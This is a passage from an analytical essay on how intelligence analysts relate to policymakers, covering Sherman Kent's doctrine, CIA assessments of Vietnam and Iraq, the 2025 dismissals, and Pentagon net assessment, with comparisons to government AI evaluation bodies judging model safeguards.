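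Kent joined the CIA in 1950 and from 1952 to 1967 ran its Office of National Estimates, which wrote the government's agreed forecasts. In the 1950s his system worked much as he had intended in his book. President Eisenhower held regular National Security Council meetings with the estimates in the briefing papers, so officials had a reason to read them and tell analysts what they needed. President Kennedy worked less formally. Ray Cline, who then ran the CIA's analysis, said that policymaking had changed from American football, with a play for the analysts in every huddle, to basketball, with everyone in constant motion.

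As contact with policymakers became harder, Kent moved further towards independence from them. He warned a colleague that analysts who spent time with them would begin to "serve power rather than truth". Later he seemed proud that he had never bothered to learn key officials' positions on the questions his office assessed. Davis, in *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations*, calls the earlier Kent the "Kent of the Book" and the later one the "Kent of the Agency".

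After retiring, Kent partly revised his position. In lectures between 1971 and 1973, he said that analysts and officials were too distant for warnings to work. He considered a warning complete only when an official had heard it, believed it and acted on it. Analysts warned too often because they feared missing something important, and officials knew this and discounted the warnings. Kent recommended "more talk between the two".

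Robert Gates pushed the CIA towards Kendall's position in the 1980s. Gates had served on the National Security Council staff and ran the CIA's analysis from 1982 to 1986. He remarked that its analysts knew how every government in the world worked except their own. He wanted every assessment to spell out what its findings implied for American policy, and preferably to point out a threat or an opportunity for the officials reading it. Many analysts resisted. In a course that Davis taught, experienced analysts cited Kent against Gates, even though Kent's book had insisted that analysts must know the minds of the people they served.

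By the early 1990s analysts were briefing officials more often and writing many more memos at their request. Davis judged that the CIA's effort to be useful to policymakers had gone from weak to substantial. But analysts still did not routinely identify the factors that the United States could influence, so the Gates reforms were never a proper test of Kendall's central idea.

Davis concluded that the two doctrines are compatible. Analysts could remain scholars in a separate organisation and occasionally help make policy, for a year or even a day, provided nobody passed off that work as an intelligence assessment. He wanted to keep the separate organisation because it gave experts time to study subjects before they became urgent. It also gave rival departments a common source and could earn Congress's trust.

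Davis's solution separates the two roles by time and place. An analyst who returns from a policy office and has to assess the policy she helped write still faces the pressure Kent feared. Davis also had no measurements of which arrangement produced better analysis, and he thought it would take a book to establish what had worked and why.

### Brown's case against Kent

In *What If Sherman Kent Was Wrong?* (2020), the former intelligence officer Zachery Tyson Brown argues that Kent's model was flawed from the start. He compares Kent's demand that analysts be both close to officials and distant from them to a Zen riddle. In his view, officials see analysts who deliver verdicts from outside as academics with nothing at stake, and they ignore the analysis or pick out the parts that support a decision they have already made. Brown thinks politicisation usually takes this form, and that officials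 would do it less if analysts took part from the beginning. He points out that doctors and lawyers work closely with their clients and still give them bad news. The cases in the next section bear on whether analysts can do the same.

Kerbel and Olcott show that some officials want more than Kent allowed. Madeleine Albright, then Secretary of State, asked the analyst Thomas Fingar what she should do about a problem in the Middle East. He answered that he did not do policy. She replied that she did not do analysis, and asked again. When he still hesitated, she said she wanted to know what he thought, though she might not follow it, and he suggested a course of action. Kerbel and Olcott also describe four official reviews between 1966 and 1996 that found a lack of direction or feedback from the agencies' intended readers. This is good evidence that analysts' work often failed to serve its readers,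 but it does not show that closer contact makes analysis more accurate.

Brown's most important example is the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962 Kent's office judged it "highly unlikely" that the Soviet Union would put offensive missiles in Cuba, and in October photographs proved that it had. Brown argues that the analysts were so independent of policymaking that they did not understand how threatened the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, felt by American missiles in Turkey.

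Kent drew the opposite lesson. In his lectures he used Cuba to show that analysts and policymakers could think so alike that neither questioned a conclusion they shared. The CIA's director, John McCone, suspected that missiles were coming, but only on intuition. Kent said that after the missiles were discovered he had asked the president's leading advisers on the Soviet Union, four current and former ambassadors, and that they would have opposed McCone. Kent had an interest in showing that others had made the same mistake. But if his account is accurate, working more closely with those advisers would only have made his analysts more confident in the wrong answer.

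Kendall's point about the three-mile limit explains the failure better than Brown's point about distance. Somebody needed to ask how American actions might have changed Khrushchev's plans, and analysts in a separate organisation could have done so as long as their remit let them study American policy. Whom analysts work for and which subjects they may study are separate questions, and Brown conflates them.

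Kent's defenders can point out that his doctrine was less remote from officials than Brown suggests. In *Sherman Kent and the Profession of Intelligence Analysis*, Davis (2002) describes a professional code that told analysts to time their work to officials' decisions and help them seize opportunities, while keeping their own policy preferences out of it. McLaughlin (2009), a former deputy director of the CIA, gives a reason in *Action Memorandum* for analysts to hold back when officials are choosing. Officials become optimists because they have to put their energy into making a policy succeed, so somebody else has to look for signs of trouble. An analyst who had argued for the policy would be badly placed to do that.

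McLaughlin still lets analysts judge the effects of policies. He says they can usually show how a policy such as economic sanctions has affected a country in the past, and he would let them say which concession might bring one side in a conflict to compromise. A modern follower of Kent can therefore accept judgements about what policies do and object only to recommendations.

Other assessments of Kent are mixed. *Beacon and Warning* (2018) credits him with anticipating later research on overconfidence and confirmation bias, but calls his faith in a science of prediction hubris. Ard cites Robert Hutchings, a former head of the US National Intelligence Council, who thought Kent's system had become too detached and had lost policymakers' confidence. The CIA replaced Kent's office in 1973. The evidence favours Kendall on prediction and on which subjects analysts should study. It does not refute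 Kent's case for a separate organisation, because none of his critics shows that analysts who work under policymakers are right more often.

### How far the comparison with AI evaluators holds

Kent's fear about the boss applies most directly to evaluation teams inside AI companies, which are in a similar position to the researchers the State Department put under its policy officials. If Kent was right that good administration cannot solve the problem, then a company team's judgement that its employer's safeguards are adequate needs an outside check, however honest the team is. AISI's staff do not work for the developers, but they work for a government with its own AI policy.

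The CIA, like AISI, informs policy but does not enforce it. Armstrong (2002), in *Ways To Make Analysis Relevant But Not Prescriptive*, describes the CIA as neither a policy agency nor a law-enforcement agency, and says its analysis should be relevant to policy without favouring any particular policy. McLaughlin spent his career under that rule and saw no conflict between following it and reporting what sanctions had done. AISI's lack of regulatory power is therefore not in itself a reason to avoid saying whether a measure works.

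AI evaluators are also better placed than Kent's analysts to make contingent predictions, at least about safeguards. A tester can run a model with and without a filter, but nobody could rerun French politics with and without American aid. Evaluators can't switch laws or industry-wide promises on and off in this way.

Kendall's preference for elected readers is relevant in Britain too. When the chair of the Commons science committee wanted to know whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough, she had to ask the minister whose policy was in question. Davis noted that Congress trusts analysts more when they are independent of the administration. Parliament would have the same reason to want an assessment directly from AISI.

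The comparison with AI evaluators fails on access. The Soviet Union gave Kent's analysts no access, so it could not punish an unwelcome estimate by taking access away. AI developers can do this to outside evaluators, who may therefore feel pressure from the company they are studying as well as from the officials who read their reports. Kent's remedy of separating analysts from policymakers does not address pressure from the company.

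The biggest difference between Kent's analysts and AI evaluators concerns the three-mile limit. Kent could leave domestic policy out because his analysts studied foreign countries, but AI evaluators study companies that their own government may regulate. A company may have added a filter because a law requires it or because it promised ministers it would. Many of the models that AISI tests come from American companies, so American policy also affects what it sees.

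In the chemistry example, suppose the developer's business customers use copies of the model without the filter, because the law covers only the developer's own chatbot. If those copies receive a tenth of the questions, they produce 62 of the 98 dangerous answers each month. Testers who explained this to a minister would have to mention the gap in the law, which is the kind of domestic matter that Kent's analysts left out.

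## What happened when analysts judged their own government's policy

Kent's analysts were supposed to stop at the three-mile limit, but American officials sometimes asked them whether American policy was working. The results help test the third premise in the case for description, that judging policy invites political pressure. The premise can justify a narrow remit only if analysts who only describe what they find attract less pressure than analysts who judge policy, so a fair test needs examples of both.

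### Vietnam: the bombing and the head count

The United States began its sustained bombing of North Vietnam in 1965, partly to cut the flow of men and supplies to communist forces in the South. A year later the secretary of defence, Robert McNamara, doubted the military's claims of progress and asked the CIA for a private assessment. Harold Ford reports in *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* that the agency judged planned American measures unlikely to deter the North. Ford, a former CIA officer, had drafted many of the estimates on Vietnam, and he warns readers that his involvement is a hazard to his scholarship.

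In 1967 McNamara asked the CIA to compare several bombing programmes, including one that would concentrate on the roads through the narrow southern part of North Vietnam. The CIA's *Evaluation of Alternative Programs for Bombing North Vietnam* (1967) pointed out that pilots had already flown about 70% of their attack missions there since January 1966. North Vietnam could nonetheless move more supplies than when the bombing started.

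The CIA based its argument on spare capacity. The road through the Mu Gia Pass into Laos could carry about 740 tons a day, and trucks were carrying about 70. Bombers would have had to destroy roughly 90% of the road's capacity to reduce traffic at all. Bombing had never cut a road's capacity by more than about 25%. If a heavier campaign doubled that, the road could still carry 370 tons a day, more than five times the traffic. North Vietnam had also lost about 3,400 trucks in 16 months but had imported at least 4,400.

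A second option was to attack transport around Hanoi and the port of Haiphong. The best possible campaign might reduce North Vietnam's import capacity from 14,000 tons a day to 3,900, but the country could keep fighting on about 3,000. The Americans had recently lost 3.6% of the aircraft attacking around those two cities, about 11 times the rate for the whole of the North.

The analysts judged the policy's effect without a control group. The air force secretary believed that infiltration would have been higher without the bombing, and a rise in road capacity does not prove him wrong. The roads' spare capacity is a stronger argument against him, because it explains why destroying part of a road would make little difference.

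*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* set out what each adviser wanted. The military chiefs wanted heavier attacks on Hanoi and Haiphong, while McNamara wanted to concentrate on the south. Richard Helms, the CIA's director, made no recommendation and reported only that no option would weaken Hanoi's determination, or cut the flow of goods enough to affect the war.

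Officials at the White House disliked much of the CIA's work. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, more than once asked the CIA's George Allen whose side he was on. In September 1967 Rostow told the agency that President Johnson wanted "useful intelligence on Vietnam for a change", by which he meant a list of only positive developments. Helms supplied the list but wrote in a covering note that it did not give a true picture of the war. By Allen's account, Rostow removed the note before passing the list to Johnson.

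The CIA did not change its view of the bombing, and later commentators have mostly agreed with it. George Carver, Helms's special assistant for Vietnam, thought the bombing studies were probably the agency's most important contribution to Johnson's March 1968 decision to cut back the attacks.

The CIA did give way on a plainer question that year. McNamara had also asked it to count enemy forces in South Vietnam. In May 1967 the American military command in Saigon put them at 292,000, while the CIA thought the total was closer to 500,000. Most of the difference was in part-time fighters such as village militia. The command still put them at 100,000 to 120,000, although captured documents suggested more than twice as many.

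The command had political reasons to resist a higher number. Its deputy commander, General Creighton Abrams, wrote that it had been "projecting an image of success" and that reporters would draw a gloomy conclusion. Carver flew to Saigon in September and cabled home that the command's officers seemed to be under orders not to exceed 300,000. Within days he agreed to leave the irregulars out of the count. Witnesses disagree about whether Helms ordered him to.

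The agreed estimate came out in November and put enemy strength at no more than 208,000 troops. The previous year's estimate had been 285,000 to 305,000. The apparent drop of about a third came largely from a change in categories, which was explained deep in the text. At the end of January 1968, communist forces attacked cities across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive, on a scale that stunned the administration and the public.

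The command's own officers later undermined its figure. The head of its counting section had told Allen in July 1967 that he agreed with the 500,000 estimate but could not accept it officially. Carver still defended the compromise, arguing that the enemy's failure to follow up the offensive showed it lacked the strength to do so.

Leaders got the CIA to change its count of soldiers, which was descriptive work, but failed to change its judgement of the bombing campaign. Ford quotes Helms's biographer, Thomas Powers, who thought Helms gave in on the numbers because he was already fighting the military and the White House over the bombing. If so, judging policy harmed the CIA's descriptive work.

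Kent's separate organisation had not prevented this either. In February 1963 his Office of National Estimates submitted a draft that found "very great weaknesses" in South Vietnam's war effort. The CIA's director, John McCone, had doubts about the war, but he sent the draft back and told the estimators to seek the views of senior policymakers. In the version they issued in April, they said communist progress "has been blunted". The situation soon deteriorated, and in November generals overthrew and killed South Vietnam's president.

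The CIA's analysts were sometimes wrong even when no one interfered with their work. In March 1967 Carver told Rostow that within about 18 months probably only "the willfully obtuse" would deny that the insurgency was failing. In December the agency's Saigon station warned that a major offensive was coming, and Carver told the White House that the station's assumptions seemed questionable.

### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

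In October 2002, while President George W. Bush was seeking support for a possible war, the American intelligence agencies gave Congress a National Intelligence Estimate, their agreed view, on Iraq's weapons. The estimate concerned a foreign arsenal, the kind of subject Kent had wanted analysts to study.

In *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a think tank, the political scientist Joshua Rovner examines US intelligence agencies' claims about Iraq's weapons. The agencies stated that Iraq had 100 to 500 tons of chemical weapons, though no earlier estimate had gone above 100. They had no new information to support the upper figure, which they based on the size of Iraq's stockpile before the 1991 Gulf War. They also stated for the first time that Iraq definitely had biological weapons. Their claim that Iraq could produce these on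 its own relied on two sources, a defector with questionable motives and a journal article about Iraq's biotechnology industry.

After the invasion in March 2003, American search teams found no such stockpiles.

Until the middle of 2002 the intelligence agencies had been candid about how little they knew. Rovner argues that officials pushed analysts towards the worst case without ordering anyone to change a conclusion. The officials kept asking the same questions until analysts could tell which answer they wanted. Vincent Cannistraro, a former CIA official, said that analysts begin to concentrate on what "your political masters want to hear".

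Publication made the problem worse. In the public version, the CIA removed phrases such as "we judge" and played down the disagreements. In Britain, a government press officer suggested issuing a similar dossier in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee, the body that assesses secret intelligence, because that "makes it more interesting to the media". When United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq and found no sign of a revived programme, neither country's analysts seriously reconsidered their conclusions. Rovner thinks that revising them would have meant publicly admitting error.

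The official American inquiries, by a Senate committee in 2004 and a presidential commission in 2005, blamed poor analysis and found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. Joshua Rovner's book *Fixing the Facts* rejects their conclusion. The introduction to *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, an SMU interview about the book, calls the American and British inquiries "fundamentally wrong" about what happened before the Iraq war.

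People disagree partly about what counts as pressure. If officials signalled what they wanted by repeating questions, investigators who look only for an order will miss that pressure. Analysts also already suspected that Iraq had kept some weapons, so honest error and political pressure would have led them to the same conclusion, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

### The dismissals of 2025

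In June 2025 the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and President Trump made strong claims about the damage. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which serves the Pentagon, assessed that the attack had done less damage than he said, but called its assessment preliminary and gave it low confidence. The administration repudiated the assessment after the press reported it, according to *The Intelligence Community's Politicization* by the political scientist Richard Betts (2025).

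The administration later dismissed the DIA's director. Julia Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, attributes the dismissal to damage assessments that contradicted the president. She is a former CIA analyst who worked at the White House under both Biden and Trump, and a severe critic of the second Trump administration. She quotes no official reason for the dismissal, so its link to the assessments is not established. Neither she nor Betts shows whether the DIA's damage estimate was accurate.

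Curlee knew about another case first-hand because she had passed on the request. In January 2025 the White House asked the National Intelligence Council, which prepares the agencies' joint assessments, whether Venezuela's government had directed a criminal gang to invade the United States. A yes would have supported using a 1798 law to deport Venezuelans. The council concluded that Venezuela's government had not directed the gang. Its acting chair refused to "rethink" the finding, and Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, removed him.

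The administration says it is restoring objectivity. Curlee accepts that a CIA review found real faults in one assessment the administration attacked, the 2016 finding that Russia had interfered in the presidential election. The assessment was written on a compressed timetable and included a disputed dossier over senior analysts' objections. Curlee thinks these faults did not justify a criminal referral of the CIA's former director.

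Sticking to description does not always protect an agency, and the clearest example comes from outside intelligence. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts jobs and does not rate the president's economic policy. In August 2025 Trump dismissed its commissioner after weak job figures, and Betts writes that he was upset by unwelcome economic data. Any reader could compare the figures with what the president had promised, without the bureau commenting on policy. An AI evaluation body could be in the same position if its findings about a model's capabilities contradicted a minister who had just told Parliament that the model was harmless.

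### When leaders lean on analysts

In *Fixing the Facts*, Rovner tries to explain why leaders usually leave analysts alone but occasionally interfere. His definition of politicisation also covers analysts who slant findings towards their own views, but his theory is about leaders. When leaders dislike an analysis, ignoring it, which Rovner calls neglect, is easier than interfering.

*Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, Rovner's 2008 dissertation, traces leaders' motive for manipulating intelligence to domestic politics. It argues that leaders turn to manipulation when they have publicly committed themselves to a policy and face strong opposition to it at home. A leader who has made no commitment can change course quietly, and one without serious opponents doesn't need help to win the argument. A leader in both positions wants the authority of the intelligence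 agencies and needs official documents that don't hedge. SMU's *Why U.S. intelligence is right about Iran* gives the example of Nixon, who pressed for a more alarming assessment of Soviet missiles in 1969, when he was trying to get a controversial missile defence programme through Congress.

The theory fits the Iraq case well, since the analysts and their subject stayed the same while the politics changed in mid-2002. It also helps explain why the CIA's bombing studies survived in 1967. McNamara had asked for them privately and had doubts of his own, so none of his public claims depended on their findings. By contrast, the administration used the enemy troop figures directly in its publicity campaign.

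The theory fits the 1963 estimate less well, because Vietnam was not yet a major dispute at home and the pressure came through the CIA's own director. It also does not explain punishment for old work. For example, on his first day back in office, Trump decided to revoke the security clearances of 51 former officers over what they had said about Russian election interference.

Rovner built his theory partly on Vietnam and Iraq, so those cases cannot confirm it independently. The events of 2025 are a fairer test because they came after his book. Trump had staked his reputation on the Iran attack, the deportations and the economy, and all three had determined opponents. This fits the theory, but three cases from one unusual presidency are weak evidence for it.

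If Rovner is right, the political pressure on an evaluation body depends mainly on what politicians have promised and how strongly others dispute it, and less on the kind of statement the body makes. A test score could attract more pressure in an election year than an analysis of a law that nobody disputes.

### The worry about irrelevance

Betts has long warned of the opposite failure, in which analysts fear politicisation so much that they avoid the questions leaders care about. According to a 2007 review of his book *Enemies of Intelligence* in The American Interest, he wanted analysts to "politicize" intelligence in a harmless sense, by taking it into political debates and answering the questions officials ask. The reviewer recalls analysts preferring safe questions like "whither Germany?", which officials almost never ask. Betts quotes another scholar, Robert Jervis, who said it is easy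 to keep intelligence "pure when it is irrelevant".

Betts did set a limit, writing that policy interests and preferences "must never determine intelligence judgments" (quoted by the textbook authors Pherson and Pherson).

Other writers agree that the fear exceeds the danger. Gomez (2023), in *Intelligence and Policymaking*, a study of how analysts and officials work together, concludes from the literature that officials rarely make overt attempts to distort analysis. He finds no evidence that keeping analysts at a distance stops officials from twisting a conclusion after the analysts have finished. A contributor to The American Interest's *It's Complicated* (2013) goes further, arguing that estimates are always deficient but "almost never politicized". These claims conflict with Rovner's less than they seem to, because he counts hints and repeated questions, which a count of overt attempts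 would miss.

All these judgements of frequency were made before 2025. Betts now writes that the process had been insulated since its beginning, with "only manageable exceptions", but that this insulation has broken down startlingly fast.

In *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations* (2003), the CIA's Jack Davis records a complaint that supports the case for description. A senior official told him that every assessment finding fault with an administration initiative amounted to policymaking, because opponents in Congress could use it to block funding. Davis did not think analysts should therefore stop making such assessments. He wrote that analysis needed both objectivity and impact.

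Later that year, Davis (2003) listed what officials may and may not do in *Analytic Professionalism and the Policymaking Process*. They may ask analysts to re-examine a conclusion, reconsider their confidence in it, argue the opposite case, or change the question from whether something will happen to how it might. They may not force analysts to change a judgement, overstate or understate the confidence analysts expressed, or attack their competence in the press to protect a policy from criticism.

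Officials could have sought a particular answer on Iraq while following almost all of these rules. Asking analysts to take another look is legitimate, but by Rovner's account, repeated requests of this kind wore them down. Davis warned analysts not to let repeated requests move a conclusion further than the evidence justified, but left them to decide when that point had been reached.

### Directive 203

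After the September 11 attacks and the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons, Congress passed a law in 2004 that strengthened the standards for intelligence analysis. Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets out those standards for all American intelligence agencies.

To protect independence, the directive's 2015 version bars analysts from letting a preference for a particular policy influence their judgements. They must also describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumption, and explain how uncertain they are. The directive gives words of probability fixed meanings, so that "likely" means a chance of 55% to 80%. Under these rules, analysts would have had to tell readers of the 2002 estimate how weak its sources on biological weapons were.

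Other rules in the directive are meant to make analysis useful. They require analysts to address the implications of their findings, including factors that affect opportunities for action. This is close to what Kendall and Gates wanted, and it allows analysts to say what a policy is doing. The directive therefore forbids advocacy but lets analysts judge a policy's effects as well as describe them.

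Curlee says the current standards also protect disagreement. Agencies can record minority views in footnotes and commission competing analyses, and an ombudsman hears complaints of political bias. But the standards apply only to analysts, not to the leaders who suppress their work. The director of national intelligence can rewrite the directive, and the ombudsman reports to the director's office. Under the second Trump administration, the CIA's director withdrew 19 finished reports, on subjects such as white-nationalist terrorism, saying they were not objective enough. Curlee wants Congress to put the standards into law and require a written reason, with any dissents attached, whenever a director recalls a report.

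### What seven cases can support

| Case | What the analysts reported on | Did the finding change? |
|---|---|---|
| South Vietnam estimate, 1963 | Prospects of an American-backed war effort | Yes |
| Bombing studies, 1967 | Effects of American policy | No |
| Enemy troop numbers, 1967 | A foreign force | Yes |
| Iraq estimate, 2002 | Foreign weapons | Yes, according to Rovner; the inquiries disagree |
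| Venezuelan gang assessment, 2025 | A foreign government's conduct | No, but the acting chair lost his post |
| Iran damage assessment, 2025 | Effects of an American attack | No, but the administration repudiated it |
| Job figures, 2025 | Employment | No, but the commissioner lost her post |

Three of the seven concern the government's own actions and four do not. This refutes the claim that analysts who only describe will always be left alone, because one counterexample would be enough.

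The cases cannot show that judging policy is no riskier than describing, because they are all famous for the fights over them, while reports that officials accepted without complaint are forgotten. Suppose that over the same years analysts had written 1,000 purely descriptive reports and 50 that judged policy. Four fights over the descriptive reports would be a rate of 0.4%, and three over the others would be 6%. Judging would then be 15 times as risky, even though description produced more fights. Nobody has the real totals. Ford, who knew the Vietnam files well, wrote in *Why CIA Analysts Were Doubtful About Vietnam* (2024), a reprint of an earlier article, that CIA analysts gave in to pressure in only "a handful of cases".

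The same bias affects who appears to have been right. People have more reason to retell the story of an analyst who defied a president when the analyst turned out to be right. Kent's office was wrong about Cuba in 1962 without anyone pressuring it. These cases do not show that analysts judge policy better than officials do.

The third premise holds only in a weaker form. Judging policy probably attracts pressure, but nobody knows how much of it an evaluation body would escape by refusing to judge. Refusing could also leave policymakers to draw the conclusions themselves. If the CIA's 1967 bombing studies had reported only the tonnage on each road, McNamara would have had to work out for himself that bombing the roads could not stop the trucks.

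## Net assessment: judging one's own policy without prescribing

The CIA studied the bombing of North Vietnam because one defence secretary had doubts about it and asked for the study. In 1973 the Pentagon set up a permanent office for similar work, which compared American forces and policies with those of rival countries. This method is called net assessment, and the office's founder wanted it to diagnose problems without prescribing remedies.

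The founder of net assessment was Andrew Marshall, an economist who had spent more than 20 years at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. He joined the staff of the National Security Council in 1972 and described the method that year in a memorandum, "The Nature and Scope of Net Assessments". He proposed carefully comparing American weapons, forces and policies with those of other countries, including how each side trained its troops and bought its equipment. He intended the comparisons to show where each side was efficient or inefficient, not to recommend how large the forces should be.

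An ordinary threat assessment might count Soviet tanks. A net assessor would also look at the West's anti-tank missiles, whether the crews had practised with them, and what each side paid for its weapons. Skypek (2010), in *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment*, says the method differs from other defence analysis because it studies both sides together and focuses on diagnosis instead of policy prescription.

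Net assessment is a third position, distinct from Kent's and Kendall's. Kent's analysts left domestic policy alone, whereas Marshall's had to examine American forces as critically as Soviet ones. Kendall wanted analysts to show elected leaders what the leaders could influence, which ties the work to those leaders' aims, but Marshall's office often looked 20 years or more ahead, well past the term of any sitting president.

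Leaving out force levels makes sense, because the number of divisions an army needs depends on how great a risk of defeat the country will accept, and deciding that is an adequacy judgement. An analyst needs only good accounts to show that the army spends twice as much as its rival to keep a division ready.

A diagnosis that recommends nothing can still have a message, and whoever prepares it wants to persuade somebody of that message. In a memo on a net assessment of naval forces, a reviewer at the Department of Defense (1974) liked the assessment's aim and its "essentially correct message" but called its measures "still rather crude" and warned that a moderately informed critic could partly discredit them.

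### How an assessor works

The assessor first chooses a competition, such as the balance of forces in central Europe, and then the measures that matter in it. Marshall wrote at RAND in 1966 that nobody can estimate one country's military power except in relation to another's. He also warned against relying on numbers. In 1940 Germany attacked French and British forces about as strong as its own, and won quickly because it used its forces in a new way.

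The same problem arose with the balance between NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, one of the office's main subjects during the Cold War. Eliot Cohen, once a military assistant to Marshall, criticised other scholars' assessments of that balance. Skypek cites his work as a warning against relying too heavily on the size and position of forces.

Net assessment analysts also study trends over decades. A defence budget that grows by 4% a year looks unremarkable in any single year, but it more than doubles in 20 years. Skypek describes an invented country, Green, that buys modern aircraft but cannot afford precision bombs for them. After some years of economic growth it buys the bombs, and its air force suddenly threatens its neighbour, Orange. An analyst who had followed both Green's aircraft and its economy would have foreseen this.

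The assessor then looks for asymmetries, or areas where one side has an advantage, which a single overall score would hide. Orange may be weaker in the air but stronger on land and at sea, so the two countries would prepare for different wars.

Assessors must also work out how the rival makes decisions. The usual mistake is mirror-imaging, or assuming that the other side thinks as they do. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), an American think tank, US analysts could not understand why the Soviet Union had built so few intercontinental weapons and so many shorter-range ones. James Schlesinger, a RAND colleague of Marshall's who later became defence secretary, thought the reason was that the German invasion of 1941 had taught Soviet planners to expect an attack from western Europe. He drew on research by Marshall and Joseph Loftus into long-term trends in Soviet military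 spending.

War games test such ideas. One team plays each country and a third team referees, so analysts can see how each side's moves look to the other.

Finally, the assessor states the main uncertainties. Marshall's office did this partly through scenarios, which are plausible ways the balance could develop over 20 to 25 years. Scenarios show which unknowns would change the result, without predicting which future will happen.

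### The Soviet military burden

The dispute about Soviet defence spending shows what the comparison can reveal. A country's military burden is the share of its national output spent on its armed forces. American analysts did not trust the published Soviet budget, so they calculated the Soviet burden themselves. They multiplied the estimated numbers of weapons and troops by an estimated cost for each, then divided the total by their estimate of Soviet output.

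In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of the share of Soviet output spent on defence from between 6% and 8% to between 11% and 13%. It did so mainly because it had decided that Soviet defence factories were much less efficient than it had thought, so the same weapons cost far more to make. The United States was then spending between 5% and 6% of its output on defence.

A reader who looked only at the Soviet side could take the higher figure as proof of a more determined enemy. Comparing the two sides also suggested weakness, because the Soviet Union was spending about twice as large a share of its output as its richer rival to keep pace. Marshall suspected the true burden was even higher, partly because the CIA overestimated the size of the Soviet economy. If spending is 12% of estimated output and the economy is a quarter smaller than estimated, the burden is 16%.

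None of this settled what America should do. A president could have used the figure to justify either pursuing an expensive arms race that the Soviet Union would struggle to afford or offering it an arms treaty that it had good reason to want.

### What kept the office going

The first resistance came from the Pentagon. In August 1972 Marshall's group at the National Security Council proposed a study of how efficient and effective the American and Soviet military establishments were. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, opposed it, objecting that several departments would run it together and that there was no agreed method. In October Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, accepted a smaller plan to define the method first, but preferred to wait until after the presidential election.

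By March 1973 nothing had happened. Marshall advised Kissinger that ordering the original studies "would almost certainly cause a confrontation with Defense", and suggested persuading Laird's successor to start with one limited study. Kissinger instead ordered a paper to define the process (Kissinger 1973, *Program for National Net Assessment*). President Nixon then approved a programme and a standing committee to run it (Office of the Historian, *National Security Decision Memorandum 224*). That autumn Marshall moved to the Pentagon as its director of net assessment.

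Laird resisted a study of his department's efficiency even though it would have been secret and made no recommendations. The eventual arrangement put the assessors inside the department whose forces they were assessing, where Kent would have expected their work to become politicised as they started writing what the boss wanted to hear.

The office had some protection against this. *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026), from the Historical Office of the Office of the Secretary of War, describes the director as a principal adviser to the defence secretary and his deputy, so no official in between could soften the findings. Marshall held the post from 1973 until January 2015, and every president from Nixon to Obama kept him. The office was also cheap. Andrew Krepinevich, who used to work there, wrote for the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) that it had only about a dozen staff and a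 research budget of roughly $20 million.

Secrecy helped too, since a defence secretary can more easily tolerate criticism of his own forces if neither Congress nor the rival reads it. But it also makes the office's record very hard to check. Skypek notes that most writing on net assessment consists of primary sources, many of them still classified, and that analysts learn the method more through apprenticeship than academic study.

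Krepinevich credits the office with foreseeing China's military challenge decades early. That may be right, but he is a former insider, and outsiders cannot count the forecasts that failed. Scenarios make the office's record even harder to judge. If an office describes ten possible futures and one of them comes true, the match is weak evidence of foresight unless the office said beforehand which future was most likely.

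The contracts also attracted criticism. The conservative Washington Free Beacon's *Trump Shuts Down Pentagon Office Linked to Russiagate Probe* reports that the office paid more than $1 million to an FBI source who took part in the bureau's 2016 investigation of the Trump campaign. Senator Chuck Grassley called the office "wasteful and ineffective". The payments do not show that its assessments were wrong, but the office could not easily defend its value because so little of its work was public.

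Others worried that the Pentagon was weakening the office. Defense Daily reported a lawmaker's fear that the defence secretary's staff were limiting it to stop it from questioning the direction of the armed forces (*Forbes Concerned OSD Restricting Office Of Net Assessment's Role*). Lubin (2025) writes in *Pete Hegseth shutters Pentagon office that helped military leaders plan* that when James Baker succeeded Marshall in 2015, the Pentagon wanted him to pay more attention to nearer threats.

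### The closure order of March 2025

On 13 March 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office's "disestablishment". His memo reassigned all its employees and cancelled related contracts (Breaking Defense, *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon's strategic analysis specialists*, 2025). A Pentagon spokesman suggested that the office would reopen in a new form (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars*, 2025).

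Yang (2025), in *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment*, saw political motives in the decision and warned that it would turn the Pentagon towards short-term priorities. There is no public evidence that a particular assessment provoked the decision. Grassley's complaints about money and the FBI source are enough to explain why the office had enemies.

The office's present status is unclear. In June 2025, three months after the order, the Pentagon asked Congress for about $3.5 million for one of the office's research programmes, according to HigherGov's *ODNA Technology and Resource Analysis*, a summary of budget data. The online encyclopaedia entry *Office of Net Assessment* says Hegseth later restored the office with a smaller budget, citing an October 2025 Washington Post report whose headline said he had "downgraded" it. But in August 2026 the Pentagon's Historical Office still listed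 the office and the post of director as disestablished, with no director after Baker.

Both accounts could be true if a smaller unit now works under a more junior head, since the official list covers senior posts. Either way, the office has lost the director who advised the defence secretary in person, and that direct access had been its main protection.

The Pentagon has another office that judges its own side, this one created by law: the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. It oversees tests of whether major weapons work before the government spends billions on them. In May 2025 Hegseth cut its staff, which he said would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025).

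The law kept the testing office open, and the office still had a director in August 2026. That month Senator Warren's office (2026) released a letter to Hegseth citing an audit by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that the cuts had reduced the testing office's capacity to oversee tests.

### A worked outline: AI and cyberattacks

An AI evaluation body could use Marshall's method to assess whether the ability to misuse AI for cyberattacks is growing faster than defences and safeguards. Capability findings alone are not enough to answer this question.

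One side of this competition is everyone who uses AI to break into computers without permission. The other includes the developers who build safeguards into their models and the organisations that have to protect their own systems. The comparison should include government rules because they affect this second group.

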